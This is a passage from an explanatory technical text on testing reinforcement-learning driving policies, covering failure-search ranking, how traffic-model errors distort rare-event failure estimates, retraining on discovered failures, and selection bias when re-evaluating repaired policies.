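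DreamTest only needs to rank candidate tests, because the simulator then checks the ones it selects. In the best DonkeyCar search, DreamTest selected the 50 tracks it ranked most likely to fail out of 3,000, and the simulator confirmed about 12 new failures. Counting all 50 as failures would have overstated the total about fourfold. The scores also aren't probabilities, because Xu and colleagues trained the model on a larger share of failures than the log contained.

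### A precise failure rate for the wrong traffic

A faithful simulator doesn't help if its other drivers don't behave like real ones. Suppose a policy fails whenever the car ahead brakes at least 4 m/s² harder than usual. If the traffic model assumes that braking follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the estimated failure probability is 32 per million. If the real standard deviation is 1.2 m/s², the true probability is about 430 per million, or 14 times as high.

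This error would be hard to notice in ordinary driving, because the share of drivers who brake at least 1 m/s² harder than usual rises only from 16% to 20%. A traffic model can therefore look reasonable in most respects and still be very inaccurate for the rare events that cause failures.

Multilevel splitting might estimate the 32 per million with a standard error of 1%. Ten times as many runs would reduce that error to about 0.3%, but the estimate would stay close to 32 rather than approach 430. The standard error measures only the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations. Importance sampling has the same problem because each weight contains the reference probability $p(x)$. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, every failure that begins with a single cut-in gets a third of the weight it should.

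The track tests used a real Lincoln, but SUMO simulated the other traffic, so they don't settle whether the results hold in real traffic. An evaluator can at least repeat the calculation with other plausible traffic models. In the braking example, standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.2 m/s² give between 4 and 430 failures per million. Reporting that range reflects the uncertainty better than reporting 32 with an error of 1%. With importance sampling, repeating the calculation takes little computation, because the evaluator can replace $p(x)$ in the weights and reuse the stored runs, provided they include enough of the events that the new model makes more common.

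### Training on the failures

*Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) presents a loop that automatically repairs the failures found in a driving policy. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled the throttle and brakes of a car following one other car on a straight road. Four numbers defined each scenario: the initial gap, the two initial speeds and the lead car's target speed.

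Dagdanov and colleagues compared policies trained with five different search methods. Each policy first trained for 300,000 steps. The search method then ran 8,192 simulations and stored their scenarios in a library, which favoured recent ones. Training continued for another 300,000 steps, with half of the episodes starting from the library and the rest from random conditions. They repeated the search and training until each policy had trained on three rounds of search results.

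In tests from random starting conditions, collisions fell with each round. The published results express them as shares of the original policy's collisions, without the absolute numbers. For the finished policies there are counts from 1,000 dangerous scenarios:

| Search method used during training | Collisions per 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 328 |
| Plain sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
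| Cross-entropy method | 105 |
| Multilevel splitting | 27 |

Multilevel splitting did best by a wide margin, but the test favoured policies trained with three of the methods. Dagdanov and colleagues collected the 1,000 test scenarios with the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimisation and splitting, so policies trained with those methods had already seen similar scenarios, unlike the other two. The comparison among the three is fairer, but the published spreads come from repeated tests and don't show how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained.

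The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula, had no collisions in the same 1,000 scenarios. Its braking had the same limit of 4 m/s², so the learned policies' crashes were avoidable. Even the best learned policy crashed more often than the formula, although it kept a longer average time to collision.

Restarting training near failures also brought gains in the later experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Eniser and colleagues, although Eniser and colleagues had mixed results at an intersection.

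### Why the old branch points can't test the new policy

Testing a retrained policy at the branch points where it used to crash is a useful check on the repair, but passing these tests gives little information about the policy's new failure rate.

Part of the improvement would appear even without retraining. Suppose each of 1,000 branch points leads to a crash 5% of the time. The evaluator runs one continuation from each, and 50 crash. Rerunning those 50 with new seeds and the same policy would produce about two or three crashes. This would look like a 95% improvement because the evaluator had selected branch points that happened to crash the first time.

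Retraining adds a second bias. As with Eniser and colleagues' bug states, the policy may have learned only the situations it practised on, and it may also have acquired new faults. When Xu and colleagues re-ran the logged DonkeyCar tracks with the finished policy, it passed 227 that an earlier version had failed and failed 291 that an earlier version had passed. Chance accounts for some of these changes, but re-running only the old failures would have missed all 291 new ones.

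Old snapshots also reflect how the old policy drove before the snapshot was taken. If the policy has a memory, its saved values may be meaningless in the retrained network. The evaluator can rebuild the memory by feeding the recorded observations to the new network, but those observations come from a drive that the new policy might have handled differently.

For a better test, the evaluator should set aside whole episodes before training, together with all their branches, because two continuations from one snapshot are too similar to split between training and test. Results on these episodes will still become too optimistic if developers keep using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 retrained policies each fail 1% of the time, and the evaluator tests each on its own 100 cases. At least one will almost certainly pass all 100, and the developers will probably pick it, although it is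 no safer than the others. To estimate the chosen policy's failure rate, the evaluator has to draw new episodes from the reference distribution and find new branch points in them.
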